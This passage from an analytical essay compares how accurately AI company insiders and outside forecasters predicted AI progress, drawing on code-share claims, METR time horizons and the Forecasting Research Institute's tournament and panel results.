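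A more junior insider also gave a higher figure than the company's own. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. He had written no code by hand for over two months, and had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put the share for May at over 80% of merged code. The two figures may use different definitions, and Cherny may also have generalised from his own unusual way of working.

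| Date | Source | AI's share of code |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's chief executive | More than 25% of new code at Google |
| March 2025 | Amodei's forecast | 90% within three to six months |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" at Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic |

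If "over 80%" means less than 90%, Amodei's forecast had still not come true at Anthropic after fourteen months, more than twice the longest time he allowed. But a forecast of little change would have been no more accurate. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025. In October, a forecast that this share would stay the same would have been more than 40 points too low, while Amodei's 90% was about 40 points too high. By May, Amodei's forecast was much more accurate than a forecast of no change.

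Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gives an outsider's view of Amodei's forecast. The technology blogger had saved the prediction for a year, suspecting that it would look laughable. The blogger then concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. This was a guess, made six months after the forecast's deadline, but the prediction looked much less silly than the blogger had expected.

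A Redwood Research post estimated that its author had earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei by doubting his forecast. One bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei did. On the post's reading, Amodei gave the forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing. Someone who gave a miss an 80% chance would have earned log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Repeated gains of this size would show a real difference in skill, but a single forecast can't.

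The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of research progress. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. A reader objected that good companies review the code they merge, and said a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made another forecast of the same kind, saying that AI might be handling most software engineering in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two would matter little in a forecast for 2050, but it is several times longer than the whole period he allowed for his 90% forecast.

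### A goal, a scenario and an admission

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This insider forecast appears to have come true on time, but OpenAI set the goal, worked towards it, took the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, because human interns need help too, but a grader who required unaided work would probably mark the forecast wrong. OpenAI's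 next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be easier to judge if outsiders agree beforehand on what the system must do without help.

Former staff have a more quantitative record. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid progress. When they later graded it, they found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later estimate was nearer 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years and one month at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%.

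They had therefore expected progress too early, but by much less than Amodei had. They deserve credit for making a forecast detailed enough to grade and for reporting that progress was slower than they had predicted. But they graded their own work, and an average pace can hide large differences between the parts of a scenario.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Nobody can score his expectation without knowing what it was and by when he thought it would be met. His statement is still useful evidence, because he was spending heavily on AI and had little obvious reason to understate its progress. However, he may have been thinking of Meta's own difficulties, and its agents were not necessarily as good as its competitors'.

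### How the outsiders scored

The best record of outsiders' forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Four of these were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

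| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the domain experts were less wrong on all four questions. They gave each outcome about 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four depended on whether language models would improve unexpectedly fast, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The domain experts were not a sample of company staff, so the result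 is weak evidence on whether access to unreleased models improves forecasts.

Domain experts in the same tournament may have scored better on AI simply because they were more optimistic about new technology. They also expected more of climate technology than superforecasters did, but there the superforecasters were more accurate. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

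Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the survey included a benchmark of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

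The forecasting error is smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had already solved three different problems between them. A forecaster could have understood the state of AI quite well and still been wrong by several years because of a difference of two problems.

Time horizons are a better test because they have a longer history and no maximum score. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes METR's measurements in *Automating AI Research*. In 2022, the best model could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. This rose to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by early 2026. These figures assume a 50% success rate, and horizons at 80% are much shorter.

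The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best published horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the best figure by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos.

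The experts' median forecast had the horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend, though the experts may not have reasoned from that trend. Doubling every four months, the more recent pace that Anthropic reported, would give about 6.4 hours.

An insider would have had an advantage here. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos when the survey opened, so they could have known that the panel's starting point was out of date. That advantage lasted less than three weeks, until the new figure became public. The forecasts may still turn out close, since the question is about December, not May.

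Some people with good access have made bolder forecasts. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it "isn't unreasonable" to expect horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching 100 would take three doublings in less than eleven months, or one every three and a half months. It may be impossible to tell whether this happens, because METR considers its present tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

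### Do company staff answer differently?

Most evidence about insiders' forecasts comes from company leaders, whose public statements are easy to quote. The gap between insiders and outsiders is much smaller when ordinary staff and outsiders answer the same survey questions. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on the LEAP panel. In the accompanying paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

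Karger and colleagues got a similar result with a longer survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists and 38 superforecasters. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. The median forecast for American economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year among economists, superforecasters and AI experts alike.

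The groups' forecasts diverged more over the long run. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 3.5% for economists. But Karger and colleagues combined industry and policy people in most of their analyses, so these figures don't show what company staff alone believed.

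The sample may also have missed the people a lab visitor would most want to interview. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Busy researchers at the leading companies had little reason to accept. The industry group also included people from startups and from companies that only apply advanced models.

These surveys seem to contradict the divide that Field and colleagues found between companies and universities. One likely reason is that the questions differed. Field and colleagues asked about automated AI research and runaway progress, which company staff said they regularly discussed at work and academics often did not. That difference is less likely to show up in surveys about economic growth. Field and colleagues also interviewed only seven current company researchers, so a few different volunteers could have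 changed the pattern.

The surveys suggest that a company's engineers are unlikely to share all of their chief executive's views. For interviewers, this difference matters most when the executive's forecast is also used to raise money.

### Haste, delay and the problem of comparison

The three insider forecasts that expected too much progress too soon were Amodei's, the *AI 2027* scenario and Zuckerberg's expectations for agents. If insiders were equally likely to err in either direction, all three would err in this one an eighth of the time, so this is weak evidence of a bias. The three errors also may not be independent, since the forecasts concern the same industry at about the same time. Outsiders expected progress too late on more questions, but mostly for the same reason, which was that language models improved faster than they expected.

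The two sets of forecasts were also selected differently. The institute wrote its questions in advance and scored every one that came due, whereas journalists and critics remember insiders' forecasts because they were striking. A forecast that AI will soon write nearly all code is more striking than one that it will write a third, so the comparison leaves out insiders who expected the right thing without attracting attention.

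The forecasts also differ in subject, since Amodei forecast how people would work and the outsiders mostly forecast test scores. Developers can train models for a kind of test as soon as it matters to them, but a company needs time to change its habits and check the results. Nobody seems to have asked both groups both questions at the time, so outsiders might have done quite well on the share of code, and insiders might have been right about the mathematics scores.

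Answers can be hard to interpret even when everyone gets the same questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first account of a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It had asked panellists how other experts would judge the outcome, not how likely each scenario was. Karger and colleagues used a similar question in which even the slow scenario had AI doing half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, so anyone who expected less than that had no suitable answer to choose.

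A fairer test would be to ask company staff and outsiders the same dated questions about both AI's abilities and its use. METR (2025) tried part of this in a pilot survey, asking eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict the effects of the same hypothetical developments. Adding company staff and questions that resolve within a year would show whether access improves forecasts or only makes people bolder.

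Long-range forecasts vary far more than the forecasts that have been scored so far. In late 2025, Anthropic was predicting transformatively powerful AI by early 2027, while a Redwood Research post forecast the full automation of research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032. In the 2026 panel, the median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065.

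These dates refer to different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. The panel's definition is especially demanding. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

Forecasters' past accuracy does not yet help much in choosing between their long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast the near future well did not lean toward any particular view of long-term risks. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave that a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%.
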